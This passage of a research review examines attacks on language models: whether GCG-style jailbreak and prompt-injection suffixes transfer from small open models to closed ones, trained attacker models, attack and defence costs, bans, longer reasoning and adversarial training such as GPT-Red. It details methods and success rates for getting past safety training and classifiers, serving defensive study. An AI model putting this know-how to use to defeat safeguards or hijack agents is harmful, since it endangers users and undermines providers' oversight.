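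Slingshot also gives a reason to doubt Panfilov and colleagues' suggestion that good attackers rely on persuasion. It could have learned persuasion during training, but it learned to use curt commands instead. It is only one attacker, trained mainly on one agent, and jailbreaking a chatbot may require different skills. But a developer who screens new models for persuasiveness could easily miss a small model that attacks in some other way.

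## Do attacks developed on small open models work on large closed ones?

A trained attacker learns by sending many prompts to its target, where the provider can see them. Working on a surrogate model avoids most of this exposure. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a particular reply more likely, so the attacker can improve a prompt in private on the surrogate and send the closed model only the finished version.

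The plan works only if the prompt transfers. In 2023 such prompts transferred well to several closed models, but they have mostly failed against newer ones.

### Searching with gradients

The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has started to agree will usually go on to answer.

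The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln P(agreeable opening, given the request and suffix)

The loss is 9.2 if the model gives the agreeable opening a probability of 1 in 10,000, and it falls to 0.69 if that probability rises to one half.

With the weights, the attacker can also compute a gradient, which estimates how much each possible token swap would change the loss. The estimate is rough because gradients describe very small changes and swapping a token is a big one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. The finished suffix mostly looks like gibberish.

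Zou and colleagues wanted suffixes that would work widely, so they added up the losses for 25 harmful requests on two to four small open models and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. They then tried the results on 388 new requests to closed models:

| Target model | Request alone | Best single suffix from two Vicuna models | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
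| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attack had four chances at each request. The PaLM-2 figures favor the attack even more because the researchers checked eight replies to each prompt. But even the single-suffix results were surprising. A string developed on two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters got GPT-4 to comply with a third of requests, and the researchers didn't need GPT-4's weights.

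Searching longer for an attack suffix didn't always help. In one run, success against closed models rose during the first half of the search and fell during the second, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The search was probably fitting the suffix to quirks of the open models that the closed models didn't share.

### Transfer to newer models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the GCG searches and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Zou and colleagues had listed among the models their suffixes could break, the average gain from adding a suffix was zero. Suffixes optimised on that model didn't reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

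Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies judged success. Zou and colleagues automatically checked replies for particular strings, whereas Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful content. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging replies by how they begin consistently overstates success, and that attacks from current versions of GCG still transfer poorly between models.

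Failures on closed models are harder to interpret, because a provider may have quietly added a filter against known suffixes. Such a filter can't explain the Llama 2 result, because Meta released the model before Zou and colleagues published their attack, and nobody can patch a downloaded copy remotely.

The best recent test is *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which used GCG to generate prompt injection strings on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tried them on seven other models. Some strings targeted a single task, and others had to work across many.

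| Target model | Single-task strings | Many-task strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

These rates overstate how often the attack works overall, because they cover only cases in which the search had already succeeded at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B.

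Whether the strings worked depended more on the target's model family than on its size. They worked about a quarter of the time on a model from the surrogate's family that was nearly 60 times as large, but nearly always failed on models from other developers. If a company publishes small open models alongside its closed ones, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss, the open models might therefore be unusually good surrogates. Hofer and colleagues didn't test an open model against a closed one from the same developer.

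Attacking GPT-5 directly worked somewhat better. TAP, the branching trial-and-error method, succeeded in only 4.5% to 4.7% of attempts with GPT-5 itself as the attacker model, but over four separate searches the better version of the attack broke 30% of the cases at least once. Access to the target's replies was therefore more useful than access to another model's weights.

Even on the surrogate, the gradient may contribute less than the method's name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues tried random swaps instead of using the gradient to propose them, the attack on Qwen3-4B did at least as well, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25%. Both versions still used the model's token probabilities to decide which swaps to keep, so an attacker couldn't have run either on a typical closed model.

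### Generators: paying once instead of every time

GCG is slow because every new attack needs a new search. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, a search for one task took about an hour and a half on a data-centre graphics card. In 2024, two teams trained models to write the suffixes directly.

A GCG search passes through many suffixes before reaching its final one, and many of these also work. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, trained a model on the successful ones so that it could write new suffixes for a request without searching. According to a follow-up, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), the generator quickly finds a wide range of working suffixes, but they are still gibberish.

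Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) trained a generator called AdvPrompter to write readable suffixes. The training alternates between finding better suffixes for the target and teaching the generator to imitate them. It doesn't need the target's gradients. Once trained, the generator writes a prompt in seconds, about 800 times faster than earlier search methods.

A generator uses most of its compute in a single training run, and little for each attack after that. Suppose training takes as much compute as 100 searches, and each prompt afterwards takes 1/800 as much as a search. The generator then uses less compute in total from the 101st attack onward, and after 1,000 attacks it has used about a tenth of what separate searches would have. Someone who wants a single answer gains nothing from training a generator, but can use one that somebody else has trained.

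Poor transfer is also less of a problem when prompts take little compute to generate, because an attacker can try many different ones. It is still a problem, because a generator that learns from attacks on one surrogate mostly learns that surrogate's weaknesses. Some attack models trained by reinforcement learning have worked against models they weren't trained against, but they had learned by querying strong targets. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models partly so that it wouldn't overfit to one.

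### When the method transfers but the prompt doesn't

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents built on large, highly capable models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) invented new search methods. The researchers gave the agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and a fixed computing budget, and had them write and test improvements in a loop that could run without human help. Small models served only as practice targets.

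In one experiment, the agents used a single harmful request to develop methods directly on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI, instead of on a surrogate. On 40 other harmful requests, the best new method got 80% past the classifier, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

In another experiment, the agents practised on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They had to find inputs that made a model produce random strings of tokens, a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then used the best methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger open model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. Two of the agents' methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning.

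The agents' methods carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but no prompt did. The researchers ran the methods on that model, with full access to its weights, to produce each attack. The 100% result therefore doesn't prove that attacks on small models now transfer to large, hardened ones. A transferable method is a better tool for attacking models whose weights the attacker already has, but it gives no direct way into a closed model, as a transferable prompt would.

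The result matters more for people who test defences. Meta-SecAlign was weaker than it had looked against the published methods. The paper argues that new defences should have to withstand this kind of automated research before anyone believes claims about their strength. That seems right, at least for open models, because the agents found the weakness mostly by recombining and tuning published ideas.

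### Why do some attacks transfer?

Attack suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked especially well on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was due to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea by training three open models, each on another open model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained each model on some of its own refusals so that it wouldn't lose its safety training. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated. This held for both a fixed set of known jailbreaks and newly optimised suffixes.

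This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the surrogate and found that transfer rose. The result is also uncomfortable for providers, since none of the training required sending the target a harmful request. However, the imitated models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show how much the same training would help against a frontier model.

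Distillation may work by making two models represent text in similar ways. A representation is the set of numbers a model computes internally for a piece of text. Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models by checking which harmless prompts had similar representations within each model. Whenever two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. But this was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similar representations don't seem to be necessary for such predictions.

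*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a mathematical example of two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any attack on the input works equally well on both, but an attack that alters one network's internal numbers typically fails on the other.

Similarity is an even worse guide to transfer between models from different families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) compared the similarity of open models with how often GCG suffixes transferred between them. The rank correlation was +0.91 within families but −0.34 between families, so the more similar cross-family pairs had slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. An attacker with an open surrogate and a closed target is usually working across families, so picking the most similar surrogate could reduce transfer.

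Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence on the idea that attacks transfer between models because the models represent harmful prompts similarly. They trained models to represent these prompts differently from a second model, which cut the success of transferred attacks on Mistral 7B from 36% to about 1%. This doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, because transferred attacks failed completely even when they left out the part of the training that pushes the representations apart. The remaining parts, one of which steers harmful prompts towards refusal, were enough to stop the attacks. Pushing the representations apart seems to have helped mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, which were far more common without it.

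Whether an attack transfers depends on the suffix as well as the pair of models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They measured how far each suffix moved a model's internal state away from its "refusal direction", a pattern that earlier research had linked to refusing. Suffixes that moved it further transferred better. Suffixes optimised on a small Llama 3.2 model, which was hard to break, also worked better on a Qwen2.5 model, which was easier to break, than the Qwen suffixes did on Llama.

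That asymmetry is a problem for attackers, who usually have a weakly defended surrogate and a well-defended target. Choosing a more robust surrogate doesn't reliably solve it. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on the most robust open models they had, and the suffixes didn't transfer consistently to the other robust models.

### How much does shared training data explain?

Shared training data may help explain why attacks transfer between models, since most developers train on large amounts of overlapping web text. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained pairs of models on data with controlled amounts of overlap. Wertheizer and colleagues cite it as evidence that overlap makes models more similar and attacks more likely to transfer between them.

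Newer evidence suggests that shared data explains little about which particular jailbreaks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from 25 pre-training datasets, with three separate pre-training runs on each dataset and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pre-trained model. The researchers measured how closely each pair of models matched in how often they gave in to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

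| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the dataset | 0.779 |

Repeating pre-training on the same data, with a different random starting point and order, lowered the correlation about five times as much as then changing the dataset did. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was still the best on a model from another run in only 27% of pairs. (The dataset did have a large effect on how often a model gave in overall.)

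An attacker with several strong prompts would lose less than that 27% suggests. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a separate run with the same data, and 92% as often when the data differed too. But all 150 models had the same size and the same safety training, so these figures probably overstate how well prompts would transfer from a small open model to a frontier one.

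Attacks on larger, more varied models seem to be more specific to individual models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models that were authorising payments, excluding a test level where the model's own instructions told it to comply. Only 83 attacks produced a forbidden payment on any model. Of these, 43 worked on exactly one model, and none worked on more than five. A company could probably avoid a known attack by switching models, but the new model would have its own weaknesses.

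## What does an attack cost, and what does defence cost?

Prompts developed on a small open model rarely work on another company's closed model, so an attacker who wants reliable results usually has to pay to query the target. Transluce's jailbreak study gives the clearest published figures. Its training runs took less than 18 hours on 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or under 288 processor-hours. The queries cost $1,000 to $2,000 for most of the closed models and as much as $5,000 to $10,000 for the flagships.

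### The attacker's bill

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the bill looks like this:

| | Most closed models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | up to $860 | up to $860 |
| Queries | $1,000 to $2,000 | up to $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Total | about $1,900 to $2,900 | up to $5,900 to $10,900 |

The assumed rent is close to the current one, which EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put at $2.95 in late November 2026. Rent was much lower soon after Transluce published. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports one-year contracts at $1.70 in October 2025, which would have cut the processor bill to about $490. But rent has little effect on the cost of attacking a flagship, since doubling it would add only 8% to a bill of $10,900.

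Most of the cost of an attack is queries to the target model, so a high price per query protects that model a little. Yin and colleagues, for example, couldn't afford to train their attacker against Sol.

These figures exclude the researchers' time. A month's salary for one person who can train such a model would probably exceed the total cost for most of the targets. Someone who downloads a finished attacker model avoids paying that salary and most of the other costs.

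*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough. The safeguards are meant to stop a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Every total in the table fits within that budget. A novice lacks the skill to train an attacker model, but a model that somebody else trained and shared would make up for much of that.

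### The defender's bill

A developer pays for safety training before release and for safeguard classifiers for as long as the model is in use. The classifiers check every request, although very few requests are attacks, so small savings per check add up. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses one fortieth of the computing power of the company's baseline classifier. Part of the saving comes from linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. If the baseline classifier added 50% to the cost of answering a request, the new system would add 1.25%.

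The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that would mean 50,000 refusals. Some of those requests are attacks, so the number of wrongly refused customers is lower, but computing costs don't account for the harm to those customers.

Testing is expensive too. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system. At an assumed $100 an hour, their labour alone would cost more than $170,000, over 15 times the cost of the most expensive attack in the table. OpenAI used computing power on the scale of a major training run for GPT-Red, an attacker model built for testing.

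The defender's total cost is far higher than the attacker's, but it can be small per user. A company with 100 million users could spend $10 million on safeguards, or ten cents per user. How each side's costs grow as it tries harder matters more than the difference in totals.

### What does doubling the budget buy?

Howe and colleagues measured this directly. Most of their models were classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters, used for tasks such as detecting spam. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so it is clear whether an attack succeeded. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input, and the main one was GCG, the gradient-guided search.

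The researchers defended the models with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of pooled and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

They then worked out how much computing power an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of this training. The trend for each model was roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, which means that

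attack compute = c × (defence compute)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, and a defender spent four times as much on training, the attacker would need to spend only twice as much to keep the same success rate. If both sides double their budgets, the attack success rate goes up.

This doesn't mean that attacks are cheaper than defence in absolute terms. In one spam test, the adversarial training used 0.001% of the computing power that had gone into pre-training. An attack that spent 0.0001% on each email had succeeded about half of the time before this training, and succeeded less than 10% of the time afterwards. Attacking ten emails therefore took as much computing power as the entire defence. The defender trains once, while GCG starts again with every email. (A trained attacker model spoils this comparison, because most of its cost is also paid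 once.)

As models grew, the balance of computing power between attack and defence shifted in the defender's favour. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computing power than defending it. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to become robust, but each round took so much more computing power that the total was higher.

The defender does worse when the attacker changes methods. Training against GCG also protected models against a weaker attack, and larger models were fairly resistant when the attack string appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end. But no model was reliably protected when the string appeared at the beginning.

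It's unclear how far these results apply to a small model that writes jailbreaks. They apply most directly to safeguard classifiers, which do the same kind of job as the models tested. But GCG needs the target's weights, and Howe and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences, which large providers use.

### Does it help to let the model think for longer?

A provider can pay for a reasoning model to reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without extra training against attacks.

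In some tests, the model had to solve a maths problem despite text from an attacker meant to make it give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the researchers hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of 35 published jailbreaks, but an attacker model that could revise its prompts succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. This attacker was a smaller reasoning model working in a loop much like PAIR, with up to 25 attempts.

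Zaremba and colleagues think the scoring is largely responsible. Early on, the attacker usually tried removing the harmful purpose from the request. The target then gave general information that its policy may well allow, and the judge counted this as a success because it was relevant to the original request. If they are right, the target often made no mistake, and the success rate overstates what the attacker got.

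Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful prompt at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

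Making the attacker work twice as hard is useful, but the provider must also pay for longer reasoning on honest users' requests. Those users get better answers, though, which isn't true of most other defences. An attacker may also find a prompt that makes the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found one that worked on o1-mini but was much less effective on o1-preview. They point out that a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning.

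Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Their prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning seems to have helped the models follow that rule. Longer reasoning did not improve refusal of harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them regardless of the limit.

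The benefit reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If every token carried an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one slip would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained injected instructions or other forbidden material. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning limit rose. These slips are often harmless, because an agent that only mentions an injected instruction in its reasoning hasn't carried it out. They matter more when the reasoning contains a secret or the answer to a harmful request.

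*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its safety rules to an attack only if the attack's components are close enough to the model's training data. If so, a model without much safety training would gain little from reasoning for longer.

In the newest tests, however, raising Terra's reasoning effort did little to stop Yin and colleagues' trained attacker. On AgentDyn, single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort and 17.6% at high effort, so the attacker needed about 10% more attempts per success (5.7 instead of 5.2). Success within ten attempts fell from 38.3% to 28.9% on shopping tasks, but barely changed on code-repository tasks (62.8% at low effort, 58.3% at medium and 61.1% at high).

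One possible reason is that the attacker had learned to write injections that don't openly conflict with the user's request. Longer reasoning helps a model notice such conflicts, so it would help less here. Low effort may also already include most of the useful reasoning, in which case this test covers a much narrower range than Wu and colleagues' 100 to 16,000 tokens. Yin and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker for each effort level, and an attacker trained against high effort might do better still.

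### Advantages that don't appear on the bill

Besides needing only one success, the attacker can reuse a trained model. Yin and colleagues' attack model worked against six models it hadn't trained on, so much of the training was already done before it faced each new target. Checking whether more training is worthwhile also takes little work, 1,800 attempts in Terra's case.

The defender's main advantage is that the attack passes through its servers. It can block an account, study the prompts that got through and train the next version of its classifiers on them. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that does all of this, updates its models every 24 hours, checks customers' identities and pays for reports of new jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become affordable for a novice.

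The developer measures all these safeguards by how much of an attacker's time they take up. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many it gets over time. Banning the testers would slow the search for weaknesses, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with how long people would be willing to spend. On this view, a safeguard can have weaknesses and still work, as long as finding them takes more time than the harmful help would save.

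### How much do bans help?

A simple model gives a sense of this. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q. Let S be the chance that an account succeeds before it is banned. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), the attempt fails but the account survives, and the attacker is back at the starting point. So

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

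S = p / (p + q − pq)

With p at 0.001 and q at 0.01, S is about 9%, so the attacker uses up some 11 accounts for each success. Here are some other invented values:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a ban after a failure | Chance of success before a ban | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 1% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
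| 78% | 10% | 97% | 1.03 |

Bans spread an attacker's attempts over more accounts but don't change the average number of attempts per success, which is 1/p if each attempt succeeds with probability p. At $20 per account, 11 accounts cost $220, which won't deter anyone prepared to spend $2,000 on queries. Bans are a serious obstacle only if new accounts are hard to get, which is why Clymer and colleagues combine them with identity checks.

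The last row uses Transluce's success rate against GPT-5-main, and bans hardly matter at that rate. They matter more during training, when most attempts fail. At a starting success rate of 0.1% and a ban rate of 1%, the first 100 groups of 16 prompts would get about 16 accounts banned.

The provider can't raise q freely, because honest customers get refused too. In the earlier example of 50,000 refusals a day, banning an account after 1% of refusals would close 500 accounts a day, many of them belonging to people who had done nothing wrong.

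The model also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, although some requests are much harder than others and a patch can suddenly end a run of successes. It further assumes that the provider judges each failure separately, but suspicion can build up over many requests, and a provider can connect accounts that behave alike. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on safeguard classifiers, presented in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, triggered many flags during development, so the institute recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic.

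The model also starts with the first query to the target, so it leaves out offline practice. If practice on a surrogate raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, the attacker would need about one account instead of 11. Prompts transfer poorly, however, so an increase that large is far from certain.

Finally, the model doesn't fit prompt injection very well. An attacker may need accounts to practise, but in the attack itself the victim's agent reads the hostile text under the victim's account, so banning that account would punish the victim.

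### What does a successful jailbreak buy?

A jailbreak may get an answer but make it worse by distracting the target model or garbling the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

The best measurements of how much jailbreaks reduce recent models' performance come from Anthropic. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions with known answers. They tested several Claude models, tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

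Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, which weaker models often failed to decode. Stronger models could decode it and still had enough capacity left to answer. Jailbreaks that added more text generally did more damage.

The loss was larger on tasks that need reasoning. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. The loss is therefore small for someone who wants a fact, but may be large for someone who wants the model to carry out a long project.

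Each of the 28 jailbreaks was a fixed template that left the underlying question intact, and none needed a language model to write it. Attacker models like those in PAIR and TAP reword the request, which can remove some of its detail. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues (2025) that found losses ranging from almost nothing for some methods to more than 90% for attacks such as PAIR and TAP. The targets in that study were older, and stronger models may be better at working out what a reworded question means. But nobody seems to have measured the loss for reworded requests on a frontier model, which is the figure that matters most for small attacker models.

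A jailbreak that lowers the target's performance is useful only if the target still outperforms the small model. As a rough example, suppose the small model scores 0.50 on an exam and the target scores 0.80. The jailbroken target stays ahead if it loses less than 37.5% of its score, because 0.80 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.50. A loss of 7.7% would leave it well ahead, at 0.74. A loss of 33.1% would leave it at 0.54, which is hardly worth the effort, and a loss of 90% would leave it at 0.08, so the attacker would do far better to use the small model directly. However, exam scores are a poor measure of harmful ability, and a small model may be much further behind on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

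Judging by Lu and colleagues' maths experiment, steering the target's choice of words doesn't have this drawback, but attackers can rarely do it to closed models.

Instead of using a small model to jailbreak a closed one, an attacker could run a large open-weight model that doesn't refuse. The 288 processor-hours in Transluce's bill would cover 36 hours on a server with eight H100s, which has enough memory for a model with 280 billion parameters. An attacker with that option benefits from jailbreaking a closed model only as far as it is more capable than the best open ones.

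An attacker can benefit from prompt injection even at a very low success rate, because they can place the same text where many agents will read it. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 2.9% of single attempts against Sol. If 10,000 agents read the same text and that rate held, about 290 would obey it. The real rate would probably be lower, because the attacker model in the benchmark had access to each user's request to the agent, and someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't.

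## Can a model be trained to withstand cheap attackers?

Adversarial training means attacking a model and training it to resist the attacks that succeed. When an attacker model writes the attacks, it can keep looking for new ones as the target improves. Models trained this way resist familiar attacks well, but several have failed against attackers trained specifically to target them.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe one such training run at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-mini to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by instructions from the developer, the user and text returned by tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. In a typical exercise, the system message gives the model a PIN and forbids it to reveal any digits. The attacker model then writes a user message meant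 to make the target break the rule, testing drafts on the target's current version. A short program checks the result, which avoids relying on a judge that the attacker could fool.

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training. Their attacks succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts on the trained model (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33). The researchers then froze the trained model's weights and trained an attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 without refusals. The attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually during its training.

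### Why isn't a fixed set of attacks enough?

Suppose a defence stops 49 kinds of attack out of 50. A test that uses all 50 kinds equally gives an attack success rate of 2%. But an attacker can try each kind until one works, then keep using it and succeed nearly every time. Training on a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness, because the target learns to resist those attacks and the attacker can use others.

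In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. The methods included reinforcement learning, searches in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and gradient-based searches. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

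| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON failed 76% of the time, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

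Meta-SecAlign, the open-weight model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. An adaptive search raised this to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results are a good reason to disbelieve a near-zero success rate if the researchers tested only old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack on a small budget. They are weaker evidence about attackers with little computing power, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed plenty of it and didn't measure how little would have been enough. The best evidence about those attackers comes from PISmith, whose small attacker usually beat the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign on the first attempt.

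Nasr and colleagues draw on image recognition, where researchers had spent a decade breaking each other's defences. The only adversarial training that gave real robustness there searched for new attacks during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack in that search. This approach takes a lot of compute for language models because, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, many attacks need a large number of tries, which would have to be repeated throughout training. The paper also describes a shortcut that the target can learn, opening its reply to every suspicious request with a refusal. Such a model looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but its safety training is still shallow in the way Qi and colleagues described.

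### Training the model's internal state

Some developers train the numbers a model computes internally instead of the words it produces. Circuit Breakers, one of the 12 defences above, is the best-known example. The developer collects harmful examples and trains the model so that its internal state on them points in a direction unrelated to the original one, which should stop it from continuing the harmful answer. This should work in principle however the attacker words the request, but Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against it on 100% of the harmful requests they tested.

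Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tried a different target for the internal state. They paired plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses, with disguised versions of the same requests. Training then made the model's state after reading the disguised version match the original model's state after reading the plain one. It minimised

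loss = Σ ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h is the state of the model in training, h₀ is the state of the original model, and the sum runs over every layer and about six tokens. These are the tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so they are identical in both versions. If the match is good, the model treats the disguised request like the plain one and refuses it.

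The defensive training method needed only about 100 pairs of requests per model. Shah and colleagues tested it on five open reasoning models and trained a separate attacker against each. The attackers jailbroke the undefended models almost every time, but their success rate fell to nearly zero on three of the five after the defensive training.

The training was less effective against prompt injection. The trained attacker still succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 37.0% of the time when the researchers trained the model's internal state, and 57.4% of the time when they trained its written output instead. Neither method protected a small Gemma 4 model.

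This looks better than Circuit Breakers, but a near-zero result doesn't prove the defence is sound. The attackers may have had no successes to learn from (the cold-start problem), as happened with Yin and colleagues' attacker against GPT-5.6. Nobody seems to have trained an attacker on easier targets first and then on the models Shah and colleagues defended.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is OpenAI's attempt at full-scale adversarial training. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

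The training is a form of self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of defenders improve together. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as a web search, and a harmful goal, such as leaking the user's data. GPT-Red may change one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It tests drafts on the defender and then submits a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the exercise, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes the original task.

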